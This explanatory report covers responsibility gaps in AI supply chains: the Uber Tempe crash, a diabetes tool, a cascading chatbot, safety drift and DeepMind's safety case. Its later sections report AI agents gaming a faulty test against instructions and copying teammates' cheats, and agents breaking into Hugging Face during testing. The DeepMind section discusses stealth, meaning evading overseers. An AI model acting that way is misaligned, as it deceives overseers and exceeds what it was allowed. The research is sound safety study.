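The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path, assuming perfect sensors. Its braking avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, but Thatcham Research, a British organisation, got a similar one when it restaged the crash on a closed course with a dummy. A standard car of the same model either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

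The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she spent about a third of the time while the car was moving looking down towards it. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and up again about one second before. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting, probably enough to avoid Herzberg or at least soften the impact.

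Uber had weakened the protection against such lapses. Until autumn 2017, two people rode in each test car. The company then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. It filmed its drivers but rarely looked at the recordings, even though its few checks had caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rule in eleven months. It had no safety division and no formal safety plan.

People are poor at watching for failures in an automated system, and they get worse as the failures become rarer. The NTSB found that Uber had not adequately recognised the risk of this lapse in attention, known as automation complacency. No public body made up for the company's omissions. Arizona did not review plans for tests with a driver on board, and the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, let developers decide whether to submit a safety assessment.

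### How to draw a responsibility model

Ryan and colleagues start from a sentence form that Porter and colleagues proposed, "actor A is responsible for occurrence O". An actor can be a person, an institution or an AI system. An occurrence is a decision, an action or an omission. The analyst also states the kind of responsibility, which can be role, causal, legal or moral. In Tempe, for example, the safety driver had role responsibility for intervening to prevent a collision. An asterisk marks anything an AI system does, because the system cannot bear blame or liability.

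The diagrams also show resources, which are things that one actor produces and another may use, such as a collision warning, a software library or a set of patient records. Resources matter in a supply chain because they may be the only connection between two parties. For example, a programmer who contributes to a free software library will probably never meet the engineers who use it to build a medical device.

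Labelled arrows connect these elements. One kind shows who is responsible for what, and in which sense. Others show that an actor uses a resource, stands in for another actor, or is subordinate to another actor, as the safety driver was to Uber. An "association" arrow marks looser connections.

To build a model, a team of people with different expertise works backwards from the finished system in use:

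1. They list the people, institutions and AI systems involved in operating and developing it.
2. They list the tasks, information and legal duties on which its operation depends.
3. They trace these back to the development work behind them, such as collecting data or testing software.
4. They label the relationships and draw the diagram.

The team then looks for weaknesses using guidewords, short prompts that engineers have long used in hazard and operability studies. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, say such a study explores how departures from a system's intended function might contribute to hazards. In a chemical plant, the words "too much" would prompt engineers to work out what happens if too much of a chemical enters a tank. Ryan and colleagues keep the established guidewords for technical faults in resources and add seven for problems with tasks.

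| Guideword | Meaning | Example from Tempe |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient or partial | The actor did the task, but not fully | Uber's analysis of the risks of its experimental system was inadequate |
| Misassigned | The task does not suit the actor who has it | Uber relied on a person to watch for rare failures, which people do very poorly |
| Overloaded | The actor has too many tasks, or tasks that are too burdensome | One driver had to watch the road and log unusual events, jobs that two people had shared |
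| Duplicated or conflicting | Two or more actors do the same task and may clash | Volvo's and Uber's systems could send the brakes competing commands |
| Missing | Nobody does the task | No state official reviewed Uber's plans for managing the risks of its tests |
| Early, late or out of order | The timing causes a problem | The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact |
| Incorrect | The actor gets the task wrong in some other way | The software classified a pedestrian as a vehicle and as a bicycle |

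Ryan and colleagues themselves apply the guideword "insufficient" to the risk analysis and "late" to the warning. The examples for the other guidewords come from the NTSB's findings.

For every problem a guideword brings up, the team considers the effect on safety and then adds a task, clarifies one or moves one to a more suitable actor. It should then go through the guidewords again, because solving one problem can create another. For example, switching off Volvo's braking removed the conflict between the two systems but left the driver as the only protection in the last second before a crash. The team would then have to consider whether "overloaded" or "misassigned" now applied to her.

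### From a weak risk analysis to a late reaction

Ryan and colleagues diagram the Tempe case twice, first showing each party's tasks before the crash and then showing what went wrong. In the second diagram, "Warning of collision" becomes "(Late) Warning of collision", and some arrows change meaning. The driving system's role was to give a warning, and its late warning makes it a cause of the crash. When a person or an institution performs a task badly, the role can also turn into moral responsibility or legal liability.

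One chain in the diagram starts with Uber's risk analysis. The company knew that people crossed roads away from crosswalks. Its drivers routinely met such pedestrians, and Uber trained the drivers on a closed course with motorised dummies. An adequate risk analysis would have led Uber to require the software to predict such crossings. Without that requirement, the software did not predict a collision until Herzberg was in the car's path. The warning came too late, and the driver, who was relying on the automation, also reacted too late.

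The NTSB's figures show where in this chain the time went. When the software predicted the collision, the car was travelling at 43 mph, or 19.3 metres per second, and had about 22 metres left to go. Police calculated that it could slow by about 9 metres per second every second on that road. Full braking would therefore have stopped it within

19.3² ÷ (2 × 9) ≈ 21 metres.

Instant full braking could have barely prevented the crash, but a driver who heard an alarm at that moment and took half a second to brake would still have hit Herzberg at roughly 27 mph. Removing the one-second wait would have made the impact less severe but would not have given a distracted driver enough time to avoid it. The software had to predict Herzberg's path sooner to give the driver that time, so the cause goes back to the missing requirement.

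Uber later simulated the crash with software from September 2018, which accounted for people crossing outside crosswalks and kept an object's past positions when it reclassified the object. In the simulation, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the crash.

Uber and Volvo also solved the braking conflict. By December 2018, when Uber resumed its tests, it had moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo which system's commands would take priority. Volvo's emergency braking now stayed on. These tasks were therefore achievable, as Porter and colleagues require. It is less certain that Uber could have dropped the one-second wait at the original speed. The company reported that dropping it caused no extra false alarms, but the new tests went no faster than 25 mph.

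### Causes and legal outcomes

Ryan and colleagues also compare what contributed to the crash with who faced legal consequences.

| Finding | Party | Contributed to the crash? | Legal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inattention to the road | Safety driver | Yes | Pleaded guilty to endangerment |
| Inadequate risk analysis, disabled braking, limited monitoring of the driver, weak safety culture | Uber | Yes, all four | No criminal charge; civil liability never tested |
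| Crossing away from a crosswalk | Pedestrian | Yes | None |
| Weak oversight of testing | State and federal regulators | Yes | None |

Prosecutors originally charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which according to the local television station ABC15 carries at least a year in prison. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023).

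In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor declined to charge Uber, finding "no basis for criminal liability" on the company's part. Wamsley quotes this finding from the prosecutor's letter in *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*. In the same letter, the prosecutor recommended that the police investigate the driver further (Fortune, 2019).

The decision not to prosecute Uber left open whether the company had taken reasonable care. A civil court could have examined that question, but Uber settled with Herzberg's family without admitting liability. Ryan and colleagues call the settlement a missed opportunity to test how civil liability applies when an AI system contributes to an accident.

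The NTSB's report could not have filled this gap, because US law bars anyone from using such a report as evidence in a civil claim for damages over the accident it describes. A court would have had to establish the facts again from other evidence, even though investigators had published a detailed account of what Uber had done, and no court did so because the parties settled.

### The liability sink

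A liability sink is a person who takes the blame for an AI system's behaviour but did not create the system and may not understand it well enough to prevent the harm. Ryan and colleagues take the term from research on doctors who use AI and apply it to safety drivers, because a driver may have to make up for the failings of everyone who worked on the car.

Vasquez only partly fits the description, because it is fair to hold her responsible for her own inattention. She broke Uber's phone rule, and Herzberg would probably have survived if Vasquez had been watching the road. The NTSB named her failure to do so as the probable cause of the crash, and listed Uber's failings, Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's crossing as contributing factors.

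But the NTSB also described prolonged distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency". Uber had 254 drivers in Tempe and could expect some of them to lose concentration, even if it could not tell which ones. Dismissing Vasquez before the crash would have protected pedestrians only if her replacement had never looked away. Uber relied mainly on the driver's attention in an emergency, yet it removed the second person from the car and seldom checked on the one who remained. Each of these decisions shifted risk onto the driver, and no court ever had to judge them.

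Other people's poor work can therefore make an operator's job harder without excusing what the operator did. Examining Uber's part is more useful for preventing the next accident than examining the driver's, because the company could change the conditions for every driver at once.

### Looking for gaps before an accident

For the Tempe crash, Ryan and colleagues could work from an accident report. To see whether their method also works before an accident has happened, they applied it to a tool they were building for patients with Type II diabetes. During a consultation, the tool rates whether the patient has a high or low risk of a complication, or of an emergency such as a heart attack, in the next six months. It also lists the measurements that most influenced the rating, such as body mass index. The clinician treats the result as a second opinion. An incorrect low rating may leave a patient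 untreated, and an incorrect high rating may lead to unnecessary treatment.

The diagram extends from the clinic staff who recorded the training data, through the makers of the software tools and the AI developer, to the clinician and the patient. It also includes two British public bodies. The MHRA approves the safety assessments of medical devices, and NICE publishes the clinical guidelines that the developers used to help define high and low risk.

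When the team applied the guidewords, they found that nobody had the task of checking the software tools used to build the predictor. Some were general-purpose libraries not designed for safety-critical use, and the developers might not have access to the source code. A bug could go undetected until the predictor was used in a patient's consultation, because no set of tests could cover the variety of patient data. The team proposed giving the predictor's developer the new task of assessing these tools for problems that could affect the predictions.

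They also found that the diagram had a place for guidance on what good practice in AI development meant for medical devices, but no actor responsible for producing it. Ryan, Porter and colleagues revised the method in *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems* (2025) and assigned the task to the health regulator.

The revised analysis examines the training data in more detail. Among the records that included a patient's social circumstances, those of less deprived patients outnumbered those of more deprived patients by 20 to 1. About 15 per cent of the values were missing for the more deprived patients, compared with about 5 per cent for the others. The tool could therefore make more mistakes about people who already had more difficulty getting healthcare.

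It would be hard to blame any one clinic for this. Its staff kept records to treat patients, not to train an AI system, and a single missed test made almost no difference to the whole dataset. Ryan and colleagues regard this as a responsibility gap, since nobody had the task of collecting data suitable for training. They add a task called "Compensation for bias" and give it to the AI developer, who has the skills to estimate missing values from the rest of the data. Estimates cannot recover the results of tests patients never had, so some bias will remain. The developer should disclose it so regulators and clinicians can decide whether to accept the risk.

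The method also exposed a weakness in the team's own remedies. For four of the seven entries printed in the 2024 paper, the remedy includes giving priority to the clinician's expertise. Often the clinician also has to discuss the prediction with the patient or examine the tool's explanation, which may be ambiguous. Ryan and colleagues recognised that these extra tasks could lengthen consultations and overload the clinician. The tool could then create another liability sink, leaving the clinician in the same position as the doctor in the penicillin case.

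### How far the method can be trusted

The method is best at finding tasks that nobody is responsible for. Companies often assign work with a table that records who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed for each high-level task. Such a table could name an engineer to prepare the predictor's safety case, the structured argument that the predictor is safe enough for its use. It would be less likely to show that the engineer depends on a software library that nobody has checked. The method's diagrams trace these dependencies, and a developer can include the diagrams in the safety case as evidence of having looked for gaps.

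The results depend heavily on the judgement of the people who draw the diagrams. The York group produced two versions for Tempe, which differ although the facts are the same. In 2024 Ryan and colleagues held Uber morally responsible for its poor safety culture, but treated the inadequate risk analysis only as a cause. They reasoned that it may not have been voluntary, because staff were under pressure to deliver and felt unable to speak up. In 2025 Ryan and colleagues adopted a broader idea of moral responsibility, called answerability, under which an actor can owe others a justification without deserving blame. In this version Uber as an institution has to justify its actions, and its staff might point to the pressure they were under. Ryan and colleagues left Herzberg out of the 2024 diagrams because she had no task in the test, but included her as a cause in the revised version.

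Both versions are defensible, but answerability suits safety work better because people are more likely to report a problem if explaining it does not mean admitting blame. Still, a court or regulator could not determine Uber's share of responsibility from either diagram, because the team has to decide whom to include and what counts as pressure. A company that draws its own diagram has a stake in those decisions.

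The method also doesn't measure how much each cause contributed. An arrow from a regulator looks the same as one from the driver, and Ryan and colleagues leave relative contributions to future work. The Tempe crash suggests that this will be difficult. An attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash. According to the simulations, Volvo's braking would have avoided it in most cases, and Uber's later software would have avoided it too. When several parties could each have prevented an accident alone, it makes little sense to divide the blame into shares that add up to 100 per cent. It may be more practical to rank the missing safeguards by how much risk each would remove and what it would cost. That requires tests and simulations like those Volvo and Uber ran, which a responsibility diagram cannot replace.

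The evidence that the method works is also thin. It has been demonstrated on two examples, which the 2025 revision reuses. The outcome in Tempe was already known, and the diabetes tool was still in development, so nobody could compare the predicted gaps with real accidents. The paper reports positive first reactions from experts, but acknowledges that the method still needs a formal study with safety practitioners in industry or a trial on a real safety case. A demanding test would give several independent teams the documents from before a known accident and check whether they identify the same missing tasks, and whether those tasks mattered in the accident.

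The revised method does not yet cover AI systems that rely on a general-purpose model for their main decisions. The diabetes tool has a single use, so its developers can follow a bad prediction to a particular kind of clinician and patient. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot do this for every product that others will build on it. McDermid and colleagues describe the same difficulty with a much simpler component, a flat electric motor for cars. One manufacturer may put a motor in each wheel, while another uses a single motor on the rear axle, and analysing every possible arrangement is harder than analysing one actual car. They still consider it fundamental to link the developer's safety work to the analysis of particular uses, partly because allocating responsibility depends on that link.

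## A chatbot made from several suppliers' parts

The motor maker's problem is harder in a product with several AI components, because each supplier has to analyse its own part without knowing what other companies will connect to it. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, argue that safety evaluations therefore overlook harms that arise from interactions between the parts. In their example, a chatbot gives a company's staff mental health support. An employee types, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." By the end of the exchange, a moment of stress has become a high-priority case with a formal report on file, although no part has plainly failed.

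### The path of one message

Neumann and Singh list the types of parts but not who owns them. The table adds the likely owners for a product of this kind.

| What happens | Who probably controls it | What that party may not know |
|---|---|---|
| The employee sends the message | The employee | That the chatbot will look up earlier messages |
| A private database returns recent messages about deadlines and late-night work | The employer | How much weight the next part will give them |
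| An outside AI service judges whether this is a mental health crisis, and returns "yes" | The company that sells the service | What its customer does with a "yes" |
| The chatbot's server receives a crisis plan and passes it on with the context | The application builder or its hosting firm | Whether the "yes" was correct |
| An open-weight model writes a therapeutic reply suited to a crisis | The builder runs the model, which another company trained | For the company that trained it, that this chatbot exists |
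| The employee gets the reply, and a formal report goes on file | The employer | How mild the original message was |

The database found relevant messages, and the model wrote a suitable reply to the plan it received. The crisis-detection service gave the wrong answer, but that doesn't fully explain the failure, because every such service makes some mistakes and whether its error rate is acceptable depends on what happens after a mistake.

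Suppose the service detects 90 per cent of real crises and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of other messages. If one message in 200 comes from somebody in crisis, 10,000 messages will include 50 real cases. The service will flag 45 of them, along with about 500 messages from people who are just tired or annoyed, so roughly eleven flags in twelve will be false. Flags this unreliable would be acceptable if they only made the chatbot show a helpline number, but they are a poor basis for putting a report in somebody's file. In this version of the case, the harm came from combining the supplier's choice of error rate with the employer's choice of what a flag would trigger.

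### The cascade

Neumann and Singh call this process a cascade: parts interact through their inputs and outputs, so that the effect of one changes what the others do. The effects can amplify, weaken or cancel each other. For products built on general-purpose models, they describe five kinds of transformation:

- **Augmentative:** adding information or abilities, for example by retrieving documents or connecting tools.
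- **Behavioural:** changing how the model processes information, for example with a system prompt (standing instructions) or fine-tuning (further training on specialised data).
- **End-user contextual:** bringing in something about the particular user, such as past conversations or saved preferences.
- **Restrictive:** removing or blocking some inputs or outputs, as a safety filter does.
- **Presentational:** changing the format or arrangement of the output.

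These categories overlap, since the employee's late-night messages both add information and personalise the exchange. The list also omits the most consequential event in the example, the "yes" that sent the message down the crisis route. Neumann and Singh count routing among the further effects that a full audit must cover, and an auditor looking only for the five transformations could miss it.

An investigator needs the component view of a cascade to find out what went wrong and the stakeholder view to find somebody who can repair it. The component view follows the data and would reveal, for instance, that the old messages tipped the service towards "yes". The stakeholder view follows control. It would show that the service's supplier can raise the threshold for a crisis and that the employer can stop filing reports automatically, while the company that trained the open-weight model can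 do neither.

Both are difficult to establish, partly because AI supply chains are often non-modular. Modular parts keep their properties when joined. In *AI Supply Chains*, Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) compare AI components to the ingredients of a blended soup. They formally define a chain as non-modular when different sets of upstream components could have produced the same final behaviour, so nobody can work back from the behaviour to the components. A fine-tuned model fits this description well, because the original and later training changed the same parameters. Neumann and Singh accept that some chains are more like a salad, whose ingredients can be picked out. Their own chatbot seems to be one of these, since an engineer could disconnect the database, resend the message and compare the results.

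Opacity is another obstacle, and open-weight models only partly remove it. The employer could inspect every parameter of the model that wrote the reply and still learn nothing about the crisis-detection service. The chain also changes from one message to the next. If the service had returned "no", other software would have handled the conversation. If an AI agent chooses its tools during a task, no complete list of parts exists until the task is over.

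### What an audit of the cascade would record

Testers of the open-weight model would give it a crisis plan and check that its reply was accurate and kind. The model would probably pass. A black-box test, which examines only the finished product's inputs and outputs, could also miss the problem. Testers might type the message from a new account with no late-night messages to retrieve, and the service might find no crisis. If they did trigger a report, they would learn that the product overreacts but not which part to change.

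An audit of the cascade would record which parts handled the message and in what order, what each part received and returned, its version and settings, and who controlled it. Auditors could then change one part at a time and resend the message to find out whether the database, the crisis threshold or the filing rule affected the outcome.

Neumann and Singh's proposal remains conceptual, with no experiment or completed audit reported. They list methods for tracking data as it passes between parts as a direction for research, and they want such audits to complement tests of models. They also recognise that disclosure has risks, because an attacker who knows a product's safety instructions can design an attack around them. The chatbot's audit record would contain employees' private messages, so the auditors would need strict rules on who could read it.

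### Safety scores when somebody changes a part

Other researchers' experiments show how much the parts around a model can matter. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six leading models on bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and the ability to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. Each model answered the same questions directly and through three scaffolds. The "ReAct" scaffold let the model reason in steps and use simple tools. The "multi-agent" one had a second copy of the model criticise the first answer. The "map-reduce" one split the question into smaller ones, sent each to a separate worker and combined the results.

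Across 60,112 scored answers, the ReAct and multi-agent scaffolds each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 percentage points. Gringras had decided in advance to treat scores within two points of each other as equivalent. Map-reduce lowered the score by 7.3 points, or about one more unsafe answer in every 14.

Most of the questions in the map-reduce test were multiple-choice, but the step that split them up usually dropped the answer options. The workers therefore answered an open question, and a final step turned their answers into a choice. Gringras found that changing the question format alone, without a scaffold, could move scores by about 5 to 20 points, and attributed this to the way each format measures safety. Some of the 7.3 points may therefore reflect a change in the test rather than more dangerous behaviour.

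The averages also hid large differences between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A builder could not have predicted either result from the average, which is why Gringras recommends testing each configuration. But the study does not support the broad claim that scaffolds make models unsafe. Scaffold type explained only 0.5 per cent of the variation in results, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1 per cent. The scaffolds were also simpler than commercial products and did not retrieve documents.

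*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan, 2026) tested retrieval by giving harmful requests to five open models under four conditions: with no documents, with a document that contained the harmful answer, with related documents that did not contain it, and with random harmless documents. Models that behaved safely without documents did not always do so with them, and some became less safe even when the documents were harmless. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025) also found that retrieval produced new unsafe answers, but the ranking of the models stayed mostly the same. A builder can therefore use tests of models on their own to choose a safer one, but still has to test the finished product.

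### Fine-tuning by well-meaning builders

An application builder that fine-tunes a model is no longer using the same model the developer tested. *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (Khan, Winecoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 models, including widely used medical and legal ones. Fine-tuning for harmless purposes caused large changes in measured safety, and many models improved on some tests while getting worse on others.

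The medical results are mixed too. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) tested medical safety in Japanese conversations, where the best commercial models scored above 9. Medical fine-tuning lowered the score of one Qwen3 model from 5.60 to 4.50 and that of a larger one from 6.40 to 4.85. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) compared judgments on pairs of cases that differed only in demographic details. A medically fine-tuned model gave biased judgments in 13 of 40 pairs, compared with 6 for its base model, though with so few pairs the difference could be due to chance. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that medical fine-tuning made one family of models safer and three others less safe. Specialisation does not always reduce safety, but a builder cannot assume that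 a specialised model is as safe as its base model.

General tests may fail to detect the damage. In a *SafeTune* (2026) case study, researchers fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions to assist with credit assessments. Its refusal rate on general benchmarks fell by only four points. But when testers pressed it to break fair-lending rules, it never refused, and 96 per cent of its answers used characteristics such as sex or religion to justify a decision. A company that sells lending software has much more reason to run that test than a model developer does.

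Fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when the training data contains nothing dangerous. *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* describes open models of up to 8 billion parameters that researchers fine-tuned on 5,000 pairs of real customer messages about bookings. The models firmly refused 42.6 per cent of harmful requests on average before the fine-tuning, and less than 10 per cent afterwards. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) found that harmless fine-tuning also weakened separate safety filters, which are models built only to detect unsafe content. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, think most well-intentioned builders do not realise that they are deploying a less safe model.

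### Agents that copy a teammate's cheating

A system's other parts can include copies of the same model. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, counting each session in which a model submitted work as one agent. The agents had to solve programming problems, but each problem had one faulty test, so no correct program could pass all the tests. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular test cases and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass.

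Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Only 7 per cent of its agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents into teams whose members could read each other's earlier submissions, which software labelled "accepted" if they passed the tests. Of the agents that could see a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated.

The teammate's example did not cause all of that increase. A third of the agents had already cheated in the first round, when the shared record was empty. The cause was a single sentence in Vaid's instructions to the teams, which told agents that the software would accept any code that passed the tests they could see. Agents working alone with that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while agents in teams with an empty record and no such sentence cheated in 4 of 68. A builder could easily add such a sentence to a system prompt, since it only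 describes how the software works.

In these teams, the agents also produced the record themselves, so agents that saw a cheat may have been working on problems where cheating was easier. A later experiment avoided this by controlling the number of accepted cheats in the record.

| Model | Share that cheated with no accepted cheat in the record | With one | With three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
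| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

In all 84 cases where Claude Opus 5.5 could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test and did not copy the cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so this result does not show that Anthropic's models are immune.

Rejecting a cheat only partly protected against further cheating. An AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the rejected code also cheated. They could no longer take the record as permission, but they could still learn a working method from it. Adding a note that an audit had reversed an acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 per cent.

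Warnings worked much better before the software had accepted a cheat. When an honest agent warned the team chat about a cheat the software had not yet labelled, 20 per cent of agents cheated, compared with 82 per cent after the same warning about an accepted cheat.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Every agent could see the work of six neighbours, and no submission carried a label. In networks without warnings, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three further rounds. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Real agents acting together, such as those that broke into the platform Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them in July 2026, have many more ways to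 influence one another.

The experiments still show a weakness in testing agents one at a time. A developer that tested gpt-5.6-luna alone would have correctly measured a cheating rate of 7 per cent. The team's much higher rate came from the instructions, the automatic labels and the shared record, all of which belong to whoever builds the team. Most of Vaid's remedies are therefore tasks for the builder, who should accept work only after the code passes hidden tests, let warnings reach the team before that, and give honest agents a way to reverse an acceptance.

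### Why nobody passes the warning on

People who build components often regard such problems as somebody else's job. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI practitioners in companies, universities and open-source projects. Most acknowledged that AI could cause harm but placed the responsibility elsewhere in the supply chain. A researcher who worked on general methods compared his position to making the equipment that makes pipe, which somebody else then uses for gun barrels. An engineer who had built a translation demonstration from existing components did not accept full responsibility for the underlying framework, and believed that "the final responsibility lies at the client's side".

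Widder and Nafus attribute this largely to modular working. Software engineers divide a large program into parts so that each person can work on one without knowing the details of the rest. This keeps complicated software manageable, but it also makes it seem proper not to ask about the other parts. One participant said nobody had given him time for responsible AI. A student building cancer-detection software did not know what the X-ray machine looked like, so he could not judge the limits of his images.

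Growth weakened the connections further. The technical lead of a virtual-reality company said his colleagues had met most of its customers in person, but could not do so with many more. Other participants had kept some contact. One preferred to distribute software to people who registered an email address, because his company could then reach them. Another wanted to know where his software was used and for what purpose. The interviews show how these practitioners thought about responsibility, but not how common each attitude is, because there were only 27 participants, some of them recruited through the researchers' contacts. The interviews also took place before ChatGPT made general-purpose models a standard component.

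*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* gives three reasons why a business that uses AI may not learn of a risk: a supplier keeps it confidential, the supplier does not know about it, or the risk arises only when several suppliers' technologies interact. A contract can require a supplier to disclose what it knows, and better testing can reveal a fault in the supplier's own part. Exposing the chatbot's problem, however, required testing the parts together, because the crisis-detection company did not know about the automatic reports.

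Some information also loses accuracy as it passes between companies. Hopkins and colleagues studied numerical explanations, which estimate how much a small change in each input would alter a model's output. When one company's model feeds another's, the final company has to multiply its own estimates by those it receives, so errors compound. If three suppliers each overstate an effect by 10 per cent, the combined estimate is 33 per cent too high, because 1.1³ ≈ 1.33. For a simple chain of *d* models, they proved the bound

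*E*(final) ≤ *C*^(*d*−1) × *E*(first) + *K* × (1 + *C* + … + *C*^(*d*−2)).

Here *E*(first) and *E*(final) are the expected squared errors in the first and last suppliers' explanations, and *C* and *K* are constants that depend on the models and the noise in the estimates. If *C* is greater than 1, the bound grows exponentially with the length of the chain. In simulations with small neural networks and artificial data, explanations also became less faithful as chains grew longer and wider.

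The result matters for a rejected job applicant who is entitled to know why an automated system turned them down, but it matters less when the information is a plain fact. A notice such as "Our service will follow length limits more strictly from June" can pass through three companies intact if each one forwards it, but often they do not. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes how poor records and divided control create a "nobody's fault" environment, in which every party can plausibly blame another.

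### Choosing what to test

Nobody can test every combination of parts. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) reports that four small open-weight models alone had about 2,700 tagged derivatives on Hugging Face. A product with six parts, each available in five versions, has 5⁶ = 15,625 possible configurations. Each test may also need repeating. Fraser and colleagues recommend several rounds of fine-tuning and testing under different settings, and acknowledge the computing and energy this requires.

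The objection rules out asking a model developer to certify every product that others might build. It is much weaker against asking a builder to test its own product, because the builder sells one or a few configurations, not 15,625. The builder must test again when a part changes, but it can do so only if the supplier announces the change.

A builder that needs more variety can use what software engineers call pairwise testing, choosing configurations so that every version of each part appears at least once with every version of every other part. For six parts with five versions each, 25 configurations are enough. Pairwise testing can miss harms that require three particular settings at once. The chatbot may be such a case, because the report depended on the retrieved messages, the threshold for a crisis and the automatic filing rule.

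Builders should therefore first test connections where one part's output triggers an action that is hard to undo, such as filing a report about an employee. The type of task can also help set priorities. *SafetyDrift* (2026) compared two Claude models acting as agents and found that both broke safety rules in 60 per cent of data-handling tasks, but in no more than 5 per cent of debugging tasks. The second model produced only 19 runs, so the result suggests where to look but may not hold generally. Builders should next test the points where one part removes information that another needs, as the map-reduce scaffold did, and those where one agent's accepted work becomes another's example. A fine-tuned model needs tests from its own field before anyone relies on its general scores.

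Suppliers can make these tests far cheaper by telling customers what use a component was designed for, how often it errs and on what kind of data, what it adds to or removes from its input, and when it will change. The EU AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to give builders some information of this kind. Suppliers do not have to publish their safety instructions, which would let attackers read them, but for a serious risk they may need to show them to a customer's auditors in confidence. Customers also have to tell suppliers how they will use a component. For example, the seller of a crisis-detection service cannot give useful advice about its error rate until it knows what will happen when the service reports a crisis.

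A sensible early test of the mental health chatbot would be to send ordinary complaints about work from accounts with a history of late-night messages and count the resulting reports. If the supplier had also disclosed that it designed its service to offer helpline numbers, the employer would have had good reason to have a trained person review each "yes" before anything went on file.

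## Google DeepMind's safety case and its outside reviewers

Having a person review each "yes" would have made the mental health chatbot safer, but the employer would still have had no document explaining why the whole product was safe enough to use. Companies in aviation, rail and nuclear energy write such a document, called a safety case, and keep it up to date for as long as the system runs. AI developers have begun to adopt the practice. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model was almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developer does not want. A year later, six outside reviewers found that the argument's conclusion covered much more than the model DeepMind had tested.

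### How to build a safety case

A safety case has a claim, an argument, evidence and a context. Suppose the hospital wants one for its summary software. The claim might be that, when a patient has a recorded drug allergy, the doctor remains unaware of it in fewer than one appointment in 1,000. The context would be this hospital's clinics, the current versions of the model and the builder's prompt, and ten-minute appointments.

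The argument breaks the claim into smaller ones that somebody can check. An allergy can be missed because the builder's software does not send the relevant note, the model leaves the allergy out of the summary, or the doctor overlooks it. If all three failures are rare enough, the claim follows. The evidence would include server logs, tests of the summaries and observation of doctors at work.

Suppose testers summarise 500 files that mention an allergy, and every summary includes it. If a test finds no failures in *n* independent trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 per cent confidence. For 500 files that is six in 1,000, so the hospital would need about 3,000 faultless summaries to support its claim. It would then have to repeat the tests after the June update, because the evidence came from the old version.

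In safety engineering, a "defeater" is a doubt that could overturn a step in the argument. One defeater here would be that the test files were shorter than real ones. Whoever writes the safety case has to answer each defeater or explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Arguing that a model is not capable of harm

McDermid and colleagues summarise several standard arguments that researchers have proposed for the safety of advanced models. An inability argument is that the model cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting. A control argument is that existing measures would prevent such an outcome, and a trustworthiness argument is that a model capable of catastrophe will still behave well.

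The inability argument is the clearest model-centred safety case. If it succeeds, the developer does not need to know who will build on the model or how well they will supervise it, and can give every customer the same case. The developer also does not have to prove what the model would try to do, which is much harder than measuring what it can do.

DeepMind's argument has two premises. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model (one with aims its developer did not intend) would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness. Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing, and situational awareness is knowledge of itself and the setting in which it operates. DeepMind then argued that Gemini lacked at least one of the two. In symbols, with *H* for severe harm, *S* for sufficient stealth and *A* for sufficient awareness:

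*H* → (*S* and *A*)

not *S*, or not *A*

therefore not *H*.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. DeepMind cited published research and its own threat analysis for the first premise. It relied for the second on tests in which the model attempted tasks meant to stand in for the real abilities.

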